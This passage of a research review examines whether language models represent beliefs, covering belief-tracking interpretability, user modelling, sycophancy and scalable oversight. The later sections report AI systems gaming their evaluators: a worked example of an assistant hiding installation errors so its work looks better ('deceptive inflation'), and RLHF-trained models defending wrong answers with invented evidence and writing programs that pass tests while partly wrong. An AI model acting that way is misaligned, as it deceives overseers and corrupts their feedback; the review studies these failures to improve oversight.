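Leslie's account also requires an agent and a relation, such as "Anna" and "believes". The colour stories provide little evidence about how the model represents the agent, because only one character has a belief at a time. If Anna thought the cup was blue and Ben thought it was green, the model would need to distinguish Anna's belief from Ben's. The ordering labels that Prakash and colleagues found could help it do this. Steele and colleagues suggest that their routers may be related to those lookbacks, but they haven't tested the connection.

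There is also reason to doubt that the routers represent belief in particular. The same researchers report in a companion paper that the slot and a shared router also serve for pictures, counterfactuals and other times, as in "In the painting, the cup is blue". A system could answer questions about beliefs and these other contexts by tracking which content belongs to which context, without knowing that Anna, unlike a painting, can be surprised or corrected. Zaitchik's photograph task distinguishes an understanding of belief from this more general ability in children, and an equivalent test for activations would be informative.

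Second-order beliefs may use the same slot with a router of their own, but each half of that finding comes from a single model.

The experiments also use only a few sentence patterns, nearly all the answers are colours, and the models in the main experiments have only 7 or 14 billion parameters. The models without instruction training needed several solved examples before they could answer questions about both beliefs and facts. Only one of the five sets of stories met the researchers' accuracy requirements with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, although all five did with the 14-billion-parameter version. None of the tests involved predicting what Anna would do.

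### Networks that track interacting agents

Language models learn from text that many people wrote, so researchers can't know exactly what an ideal predictor would represent. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict sequences of symbols that simple artificial agents exchange. Each agent has a hidden state that changes in response to the symbols it receives and affects the symbols it sends.

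An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would assign a probability to each hidden state. With two agents in states r and s, it might seem that she has to consider every combination of the two. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that she can keep two separate lists instead, as long as the two states are unrelated at the start and she sees every symbol:

P(r, s | symbols so far) = P(r | symbols so far) × P(s | symbols so far)

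The agents affect each other only through the symbols. Once she has seen all the symbols, learning more about one agent's hidden state would not help her infer the other's.

This saves a great deal of space. In one experiment, the agents pass symbols around a ring, as in the game of telephone. Each agent has three hidden states and three possible symbols waiting to go out, which makes nine combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so eight numbers are enough to describe them. For N agents, separate lists need 8N numbers, while a joint list needs 9^N − 1:

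| Agents | Separate lists | Joint list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

The trained networks used separate representations. In an experiment with two agents, simple probes recovered the ideal probabilities for each agent, accounting for at least 99.2% of their variation. With three to five agents in the ring, the number of directions needed to capture most of the variation in the networks' activations was within one of the number that separate lists would require.

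To check whether the networks used these representations, the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with an estimate from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer would predict from the new combination. Such changes were less effective with some other kinds of agents.

The advantage depends on seeing every agent's symbols. When the researchers hid one agent's symbols, an ideal observer in their example could no longer treat the agents separately and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks' activations also spread over more dimensions.

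Ehrlich and colleagues call these probabilities "beliefs", but they are the observer's beliefs about the agents, not beliefs the agents hold. Similarly, someone who hears a fridge humming can estimate whether its motor is on without attributing beliefs to the fridge. Like the state of the motor, the hidden states in these experiments affect what the agent does next, but they don't describe the world and so can't be false.

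To represent Sally's belief, an observer would have to estimate a hidden state that is about the marble, and distinguish where Sally thinks the marble is from where it actually is. Researchers could test for this by training networks on agents that search for objects they can't always see. The present result makes it plausible that such a network would track each agent separately. But it doesn't show that a network has discovered agents, because, as the researchers prove, any pair of interacting sequences can be described as the output of two agents in a loop.

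### Could the method produce the result?

A search through thousands of dimensions for a subspace that changes a model's answer may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a general version of this worry in 2025: if a search can use complicated enough translations between activations and an algorithm's steps, it can match a network to an algorithm that the network doesn't follow.

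Steele and his co-authors respond by limiting their search to simple linear subspaces and comparing the results with those from random subspaces. They also point out that they found some effects the search didn't aim for. For example, a subspace they optimised solely to change answers about beliefs also changed answers about facts. Removing the routers from ordinary runs provides even better evidence, because removing a subspace the model didn't use should make little difference.

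One of their other checks failed, however. Adding a belief router to a question already about a belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some answers. The researchers think the copied activations differed slightly from any the model would produce for such a question. This failure is a reason to trust the general division between slot and router more than the exact directions they identified.

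The objection is weaker against the restaurant experiments. Prakash and colleagues got their main results both by copying a subspace and by copying all the activations at a token, which involves no search. Copying all the activations shows less precisely which part of them mattered, but the model's answer of "beer" would be hard to explain as an accident when neither story had that answer.

### When does an internal state represent a belief?

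Even a subspace that the model uses might not count as a representation of belief. In 2025, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for when a language model's internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Their criteria concern the model's own beliefs, but we can adapt them to its representations of other people's beliefs.

- **Accuracy.** The representation should match what the character would believe, given what she saw. The models meet this condition in simple stories, but the researchers chose models and stories for which they do.
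- **Coherence.** What the model attributes to a character should fit together, so if researchers change its representation of one belief, every prediction that depends on that belief should change too. These experiments hardly test this.
- **Uniformity.** The model should represent beliefs in the same way across different subjects. The evidence is mixed. A belief router from sentences with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in one model, but Llama used different directions for the restaurant stories and the Noor stories.
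- **Use.** The representation should affect what the model does. It clearly affects answers about beliefs. The evidence that it affects predictions of behaviour is much weaker, and comes mainly from the steering experiments on Mistral.

Steele and his co-authors take no position on whether their routers meet such conditions. They claim only that these parts of the activations control which answer the model gives. That is enough to show that the models separate what Anna thinks from what is true in these stories, but it doesn't show whether they would use her belief for anything other than reporting it.

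None of these experiments involves a real user, a long conversation, or the internals of a current frontier model. The researchers could study only the commercial models' answers because they had no access to the activations.

Conversations also pose a different problem from the stories. In the stories, both the belief and the fact appear in the text, so the model can answer by picking the right word from the story. A user who is wrong about the capital of Australia usually won't add that it is Canberra, so the model has to recall the fact from training and infer the belief from what the user takes for granted. These experiments don't show whether the model would use the same slot and routers to keep the two apart.

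## Can an assistant tell what its user wrongly believes?

An assistant has to infer its user's beliefs from their conversation, because no narrator tells it what she has seen or whether she is right. If she asks why Australia chose Sydney as its capital, she probably believes, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital. Her beliefs may also change as they talk, sometimes because of what the assistant tells her.

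The assistant may also be the one that is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the assistant gets 95% of such questions right, the user gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the user is wrong is then:

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

Now suppose she is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, in a subject where the assistant is right only 70% of the time. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.11 that she is the one who is wrong when they disagree. An assistant that took every disagreement as a sign that she held a false belief would usually be mistaken.

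### When the user states her belief

The simplest case is a user who says outright what she believes. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as part of a set of 13,000 questions for 24 language models. In one task, the user says "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is "yes" whether or not the claim is true.

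Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since GPT-4o, in May 2024, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% and the older models' by 15.5%. Zou gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If you tell ChatGPT that you believe people use only 10% of their brains, and then ask what fraction you believe they use, it explains that this is a myth instead of answering. He concludes that current models lack a complete or consistent model of their users.

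A more charitable explanation is that the models understood the user's belief but were correcting the claim. People often say "I believe" to make a claim, and a helpful listener responds to the claim. A friend who corrects you about the 10% still understands what you believe. This would also explain why the models did better with Mary, who isn't there to be corrected.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models by adding an instruction about fact-checking. The table gives their average accuracy on false claims that the user said she believed, thought, supposed or was certain of:

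| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the claim | 37.2% |
| The model may check the claim | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the claim | 80.7% |

One sentence of instruction removed most of the errors. The models' written reasoning suggests the same cause, since they answered correctly on false claims 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts and 75.8% when they didn't. When the user's belief was worded "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones, but with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points higher. You would expect this reversal from a model that tends to correct mistakes, because a user who doubts a false claim is right.

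So the charitable explanation is largely correct, at least for these models. But the task can't show much about whether they model users' beliefs, because the answer is in the user's own words and a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. An instruction not to check facts might just make "yes" more likely. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a separate experiment that reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. Its accuracy at acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging the same claims false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models improved much less or not at all.

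### When she just asserts something

Users usually state their beliefs without saying "I believe". A listener can still infer that someone who says "it's raining" believes it, because people normally assert what they believe. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that, as a result, nobody can sensibly assert "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", even though it may be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. The speaker would imply in the first half that she believes it's raining, then deny believing it in the second.

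Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 200 sentences of this kind. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Context also affected their responses. In one version, a character called Robin reads the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it. With reasoning switched on, this context raised the models' acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

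The researchers then checked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They asked the models how likely Robin was to say each of several sentences in each of twelve situations. Separately, they gave the models a sentence and asked which situation she was likely to be in. The second set of answers should follow from the first, as with inverse planning.

Most of the models' predictions of what a person would say didn't match their explanations of what the person said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and would not say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that sentence, many accepted this situation as a possible explanation. With reasoning on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where they were possible,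 depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox rather than work out what the speaker believes. The mismatch resembles the one between GPT-4o's predictions and explanations. But part of it could come from the method. Someone who hears a strange sentence has to choose among unlikely explanations, and the researchers converted graded ratings into "possible" or "impossible". We would need human answers to the same questions to know how much consistency to expect.

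### Beliefs hidden in questions

A question can reveal a belief without stating it. Someone who asks "When did Tom stop smoking?" takes for granted that he used to smoke, which linguists call a presupposition. Presuppositions make conversation efficient, as *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) points out, but they become a risk when they are false. A patient might ask how to put her affairs in order now that nothing can treat her cancer, when there are treatments. An answer about wills could be accurate and still leave her believing that her cancer can't be treated.

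*Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested models on patients' questions of this kind and found that no frontier model of the time corrected more than 30% of the false presuppositions. Models with better medical knowledge weren't reliably better at correcting them. Other language models had written the questions to be difficult, so the figure doesn't measure how often models miss ordinary patients' mistakes. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) covered health, science and general knowledge, and found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. They were only 2% to 11% more accurate than models without reasoning, and their accuracy still depended on how strongly the user expressed the assumption.

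One way to catch false presuppositions is to have the model list a question's presuppositions and check each one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that such methods reject too many true presuppositions, because the fact-checking step rejects any it can't prove. Mistaken objections can then outnumber correct ones, since most questions contain no false presupposition. Suppose 50 questions in 1,000 do, and a checker objects to 90% of those but also to 10% of the other 950. It will make 45 correct objections and 95 mistaken ones, so about two-thirds of its objections will be wrong.

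These tests also score only whether the model challenges the assumption. For example, *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives a reply 1 if it challenges the assumption and 0 if it accepts it. A model might get 0 because it didn't notice the user's belief, shared it, or noticed the mistake and said nothing.

### When she changes her mind

Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and thinks the restaurant takes same-day bookings. The manager then tells him that it needs 24 hours' notice. An assistant following the conversation should know what Alex believes now, but it may also need to remember what he believed before. If he has already invited guests for tonight because of the old belief, someone should remind him to call them.

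Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six models on conversations like this one, using a question set called DToM-Track. Two copies of a language model played the characters. Before speaking, each wrote down a thought that the other couldn't see, and the researchers decided in advance when a character would change his mind. They kept 5,794 multiple-choice questions after another model checked them. Guessing would score 25%.

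| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| When did the character's mental state change? | 67.5% |
| What was it after the change? | 63.9% |
| What was it at a particular turn? | 50.1% |
| What did he think the other character believed? | 47.2% |
| What was he or the other character mistaken about? | 44.7% |
| What was it before the change? | 27.7% |

The models usually identified correctly that Alex had changed his mind and what he now thought, but their answers about what he used to think were barely better than guesses on average. Two of the smaller models scored only 12.1% and 15.6%. A model has to favour a particular wrong answer to score that far below chance, and that answer is probably the new belief, which is one of the options in the restaurant example. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to give recent information too much weight.

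Bigger models did better, but the best, Llama 3.3 70B, got only 40.9% of the "before" questions right. None of the six is a current frontier model, and nobody has tested people on the questions. Phrases such as "Actually" and "Wait" marked the changes, which probably made them easier to spot than in real conversations. Only about a fifth of the questions are about beliefs, and the rest are about intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.

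### Does the model have an internal picture of its user?

A model could infer more about its user than its replies show. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were right 91% to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the model had formed an internal representation of the user.

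*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the exercise without a language model. A simple classifier that sees only short sequences of words and letters in the user's messages does almost as well, scoring 91% to 98%. The users in these conversations were language models playing a role, and their wording revealed the role. The probes' accuracy therefore can't show that Llama had a model of its user, although it may have had one.

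Interventions provide better evidence. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, gave models real conversations and asked multiple-choice questions about the user, such as what her education or income was likely to be. They trained a small component to compress a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy that hadn't seen the conversation. The component learned to make the second copy give the same answers about the user as the first.

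When the researchers changed these numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, its answer about the chosen attribute changed 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The changes weren't very precise, because answers about other attributes also changed 37% of the time. They also affected the model's responses to requests that didn't ask about the user. Changing the income it had inferred changed its travel recommendations, and changing the user's apparent intent altered whether it refused the same harmful request.

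This is good evidence that these models form a picture of the user and act on it. But the picture contains facts about her, such as her education and whether she seems to want the truth, rather than her own beliefs, such as what she thinks the capital of Australia is. To show that a model represents her beliefs, researchers would need to change its record of that opinion and check that the model then explains her mistake differently but still answers that the capital is Canberra.

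### Why a model agrees with a mistake

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. By the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), this includes quietly proceeding as if a false premise were true. It is a useful case to study because there are three quite different reasons why a model might agree, and only one of them requires it to keep the user's belief apart from its own view of the facts. The table gives what you would expect in each case:

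| Why the model agrees | Answer when the user gives no opinion | Answer when the user has given a wrong opinion but won't see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know the fact | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| It adopts the user's view | Right | Wrong |
| It keeps track of both and defers to the user | Right | Right |

Researchers can rule out ignorance by using only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, as *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does. The user's remark may also be real evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) points out that a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis isn't being sycophantic, so it uses questions on which users are unlikely to know anything that the model doesn't.

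In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, although this includes questions they might have got wrong anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference. The researchers then examined Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer. A preference for the correct answer developed in the later layers when the user gave no opinion, but it never became strong when the user gave a wrong one. The model therefore doesn't seem to have settled on the right answer and then hidden it, which favours the second explanation over the third.

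*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components that cause sycophancy in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions that each model answered correctly on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about the user's opinion reaches the last token at around layer 12, and the model retrieves its own answer from layer 17 onwards. A few attention heads carry the opinion. Mostly the same heads carry it when the user describes an answer, such as hydrogen, without naming it, so they aren't just copying a word. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion.

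So the model at first holds the user's opinion separately from its answer. But this decoupling then fails, because the model uses the opinion to choose its answer, and the heads that retrieve the answer encode the user's mistake. In the colour stories, by contrast, models could use their value slot and routers to report Anna's belief without changing what they said about the cup.

The user can also express doubt without suggesting another answer, by asking "Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that a largely different set of heads was responsible when the model changed its answer after this question. Several of them strongly encoded the correct answer just as the model abandoned it, apparently to suppress it. This is closer to the third explanation, because the model still has the fact when it changes its answer.

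The best evidence about recent commercial models comes from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They asked questions that the models could answer, and added a claim from the user supporting a wrong option. In one experiment, they told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. If a model knows the right answer and agrees with the user to please them, it should give the right answer when the user won't see it. The user's claim had about the same effect in both conditions.

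The models also followed false claims from sources other than the user, more often when the source had a better record. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts consists mostly of giving the user's word too much weight as evidence.

That fits the second explanation, but using a private grader can't rule out every kind of deference. The researchers told the models in both conditions that only correctness counted, which may have removed the motive to please. A model could also have learned to agree with users during training, perhaps from evaluators who shared the users' mistakes, and that habit could persist even when there was no one to please. The user had some special influence, since models followed her unsupported claims more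 often than those of a neutral third party.

If sycophancy comes from misjudging evidence, making a model more stubborn won't cure it. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, but Opus also accepted only 27% of suggestions from reliable sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. The researchers also set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models. The models then agreed with users less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Such a model needs a better estimate of who is likely to be wrong and a way to record what the user thinks without acting on it.

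### Programs built to model mistakes

Tutoring programs had a way to identify a user's wrong beliefs decades ago. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a program that represented arithmetic as a network of small procedures. It could reproduce a pupil's mistakes by replacing one procedure with a faulty version, or "bug". Teachers practised on it by setting problems for an imaginary pupil and working out which bug she had.

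Suppose a pupil writes that 52 − 37 = 25. She may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so that 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or she may have borrowed a ten correctly, so that 12 − 7 = 5, but forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column to 4. The right problem can tell the two apart:

| Problem | Correct answer | Always takes the smaller digit from the larger | Borrows but doesn't reduce the tens |
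|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 − 38 | 26 | 34 | 36 |

The first problem can't reveal either bug, and the second shows only that something is wrong. If the pupil answers 34 to the third, the teacher knows to teach her borrowing. If she answers 36, she already borrows and needs a reminder of the last step.

A bug is a faulty procedure, not quite a false belief, but the program handles it the way a model of beliefs should handle a false belief. It keeps the pupil's method separate from the correct one and runs the pupil's method to predict which wrong answers the pupil will give.

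Knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s, is simpler. It estimates the probability L that a pupil has learned a skill, and updates it after every answer. Let s be the chance that she slips up despite having the skill, and g the chance that she guesses correctly without it. After a wrong answer, the new estimate is:

L′ = L × s / (L × s + (1 − L) × (1 − g))

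With L = 0.5, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, this gives 0.11. The program then adds the chance that she learned the skill from this attempt. If a pupil who lacked the skill had a 0.1 chance of learning it, the estimate becomes 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.20.

In this standard form, the program would give the same estimate to the pupil who wrote 34 and the one who wrote 36. It tracks whether pupils know how to subtract, but not what they do when they don't. BUGGY can distinguish the two only because its designers listed the bugs in advance and supplied the correct method, so it can't handle a pupil who makes a new kind of mistake or knows more than the program. A language model can discuss almost any subject and isn't limited to a list of bugs. A fair test of whether it models a pupil's mistake would show it 52 − 37 = 25, ask it which problem to set next, and, after the pupil answers that problem, ask it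 to predict her next wrong answer.

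## What does a system learn when its human evaluators misjudge what it did?

In 2017, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from evaluators who watched videos of its attempts. Lang and Forré recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their positive feedback rewarded the hand for looking as if it had grasped the ball.

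Like Sally, an evaluator who misjudges what happened acts on a false belief, and her action is the feedback. To use that feedback to learn what she wants, a training method has to allow for what she thought had happened, just as we need to know where the flatmate thinks the biscuits are before we can use her walk to a cupboard to infer what she wants. A method that treats the evaluator's feedback as a response to what actually happened will conclude that she likes hovering. The hand can learn to hover without representing her beliefs, just as the robot learned to hide Olivia's laptop without representing Olivia's.

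### Hidden errors and unnecessary proof

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training produces when evaluators see only part of what happens. In one example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The log normally shows whether the CUDA installation succeeded, but the assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace.

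A log that mentions only the driver therefore has two explanations. The assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Lang and colleagues collect the evaluator's beliefs in a matrix, B. Each row is something she might see, each column is a sequence of events that might have occurred, and each entry is the probability she gives to that sequence after seeing that log. The main part of the matrix looks like this if she thinks the two explanations are equally likely:

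| What the log shows | Stopped after the driver | CUDA failed, error hidden | CUDA failed, error shown | CUDA succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver, then a CUDA error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driver, then CUDA success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *True value of the sequence* | 1 | −5 | −4 | 11 |

Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence s. After seeing a log o, the evaluator's estimate of its value is:

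(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

For the log that shows only the driver, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. When she compares two logs, the probability that she prefers o to o′ is:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

As before, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β means she picks the better option more reliably. The standard training method assumes she compares the true values of the two sequences. With enough comparisons, it therefore learns how good each sequence looks to her and treats that as the sequence's true value.

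If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant's three options have these average values:

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, although installing normally is better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant's behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and she overestimates its value by more on average. In this example, training stops favouring hidden errors only when she thinks the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is above 5/6, because silence then looks worse to her than an error message.

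A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, she values stopping at −4.4 and a normal attempt, which will probably fail, at −2.5, so training favors the attempt. The researchers call this overjustification, meaning that the assistant gives up true value to keep the evaluator from underestimating it.

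In another of their examples, the assistant is supposed to install the NumPy package, and by default the log records only errors. A log with no errors could mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never tried. An evaluator who usually assumes it never tried will teach it to prove success with a long log that she doesn't want to read. One who usually assumes success will teach it not to install NumPy at all.

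Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a policy that isn't the best over the one that is, if the same events always produce the same log. The problem depends on the evaluator not knowing how the assistant behaves. If she knew its policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she would know how often a failure has occurred when the log is silent, and her estimates would be right on average.

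### Evidence from real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could see the whole passage or program, so they were limited by how much they could check in the time.

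The researchers couldn't afford to have people judge every output during training, so they used automatic substitutes. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

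| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training rarely made the models' outputs more correct, but evaluators approved them more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

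Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this may come from major bugs in the training. The code cut off most passages so early that the model usually couldn't have found the answer, and it didn't give the reward model the passage. This left the model with little to learn except how to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems in one of the question-answering experiments, the model's answers became more correct as its reward rose.

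They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Real evaluators also often lack the time to read a long document, but they can usually check parts of it, and the model they are judging can normally read it. So Wen and colleagues' results are useful evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, but a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

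The bugs also affect how we should interpret the misleading arguments, because a model that never saw the relevant part of the passage can't have been hiding the right answer. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that almost perfectly detects a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their models' mistakes. You would expect this if the models had no internal record of being wrong, although a probe can also fail for other reasons.

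### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers know the evaluator's beliefs, they can look for values that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the choices she made. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had set. In the table, "suspicion" is how likely she thinks a silent log is to conceal a failure, and "trust" is how likely she thinks it is to mean success.

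| Example | Standard training | Training that allows for her beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, usually fails, suspicion 0.9 | Installs normally | Stops | Stops |
| CUDA, succeeds half the time, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs normally |
| NumPy, trust 0.9 | Doesn't install it | Installs with the short log | Installs with the short log |
| NumPy, trust 0.1 | Installs with the long log | Installs with the short log | Installs with the short log |

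The correction restored the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the fourth because her feedback didn't contain enough information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the assistant had been set to hide errors. Her choices therefore depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Both are worth 11, but if she thinks they are equally likely, she would make the same choices if success with errors hidden were worth 21 and ordinary success 1. An assistant that learned those values would hide errors.

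The feedback also fails to determine the values in the CUDA case that worked, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. The feedback determines the values only in the NumPy examples. In the other cases, a method that allows for the evaluator's beliefs can settle on values that fit all her choices and still lead to worse behaviour than standard training would.

### From believed features to values

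Nobody who watches a robot assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe what happened by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let ξ be everything that happened and o what the evaluator saw. For each feature ω, λ is how far the feature was actually present, ε is how far she believes it was, and R is how much she values it. Then:

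True value: G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) × R_ω

Feedback: G_O(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) × R_ω

Both lines use the same worths and differ only in the amounts of the features. A human belief model consists of the list of features, the actual and believed amounts of each, and any limits on what the worths could be. The task is to find R from this model and the feedback, then use R to calculate the true values.

Suppose the evaluator cares about two features of the robot's behaviour: grasping the ball, which is worth 10 to her, and damaging it, which is worth −20. The developers don't know these numbers.

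| What the hand does | Actual (grasp, damage) | Believed (grasp, damage) | True value | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the ball | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hovers in front of it | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Grasps it gently | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Grasps it and cracks the back | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | −10 | 10 |

A method that ignores her beliefs learns from the second row that hovering is worth 10. A method that accounts for her mistaken belief that the hand had grasped the ball learns instead that *grasping* is worth 10, and can infer that hovering is worth nothing.

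The last row is harder because she never sees a crack in any of these clips. The worth of damage is always multiplied by zero, so her feedback would be the same whether it was −20, 0 or 50. If training settled on 50, the hand would learn to crack balls.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it and the feedback together determine the true value of everything that could happen. This is the case if, for example, every possible outcome's actual features are a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed to be true at some point. In the robot example, adding one clip in which the evaluator thinks the hand has grasped and cracked the ball would be enough. Her feedback would be −10, and since grasping is worth 10, damage must be worth −20.

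Even if she had mistaken a shadow for a crack in that clip, the developers would learn the same thing from her feedback, as long as they knew what she thought she saw. She can be wrong about many cases, but for each bad feature there must be at least one case where she believes it is present.

Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator judges four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Her feedback is then compatible with values that reward security holes. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which she notices a hole, removes the ambiguity.

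Background knowledge can also fill the gap. If the developers already knew that the evaluator minds damage exactly twice as much as she likes a grasp, they could work out both values from her feedback on one gentle grasp. In a more detailed example, an evaluator watches a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid from below, so any sequence of events looks the same to her as its upside-down mirror image. The developers can work out the true values from her feedback if they can assume that she values a sequence and its mirror image equally. Without that assumption, they can't rule out that she likes a press in one position and dislikes it equally in the mirror image, because the two would cancel out in her feedback.

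### Substitutes for the evaluator's own belief model

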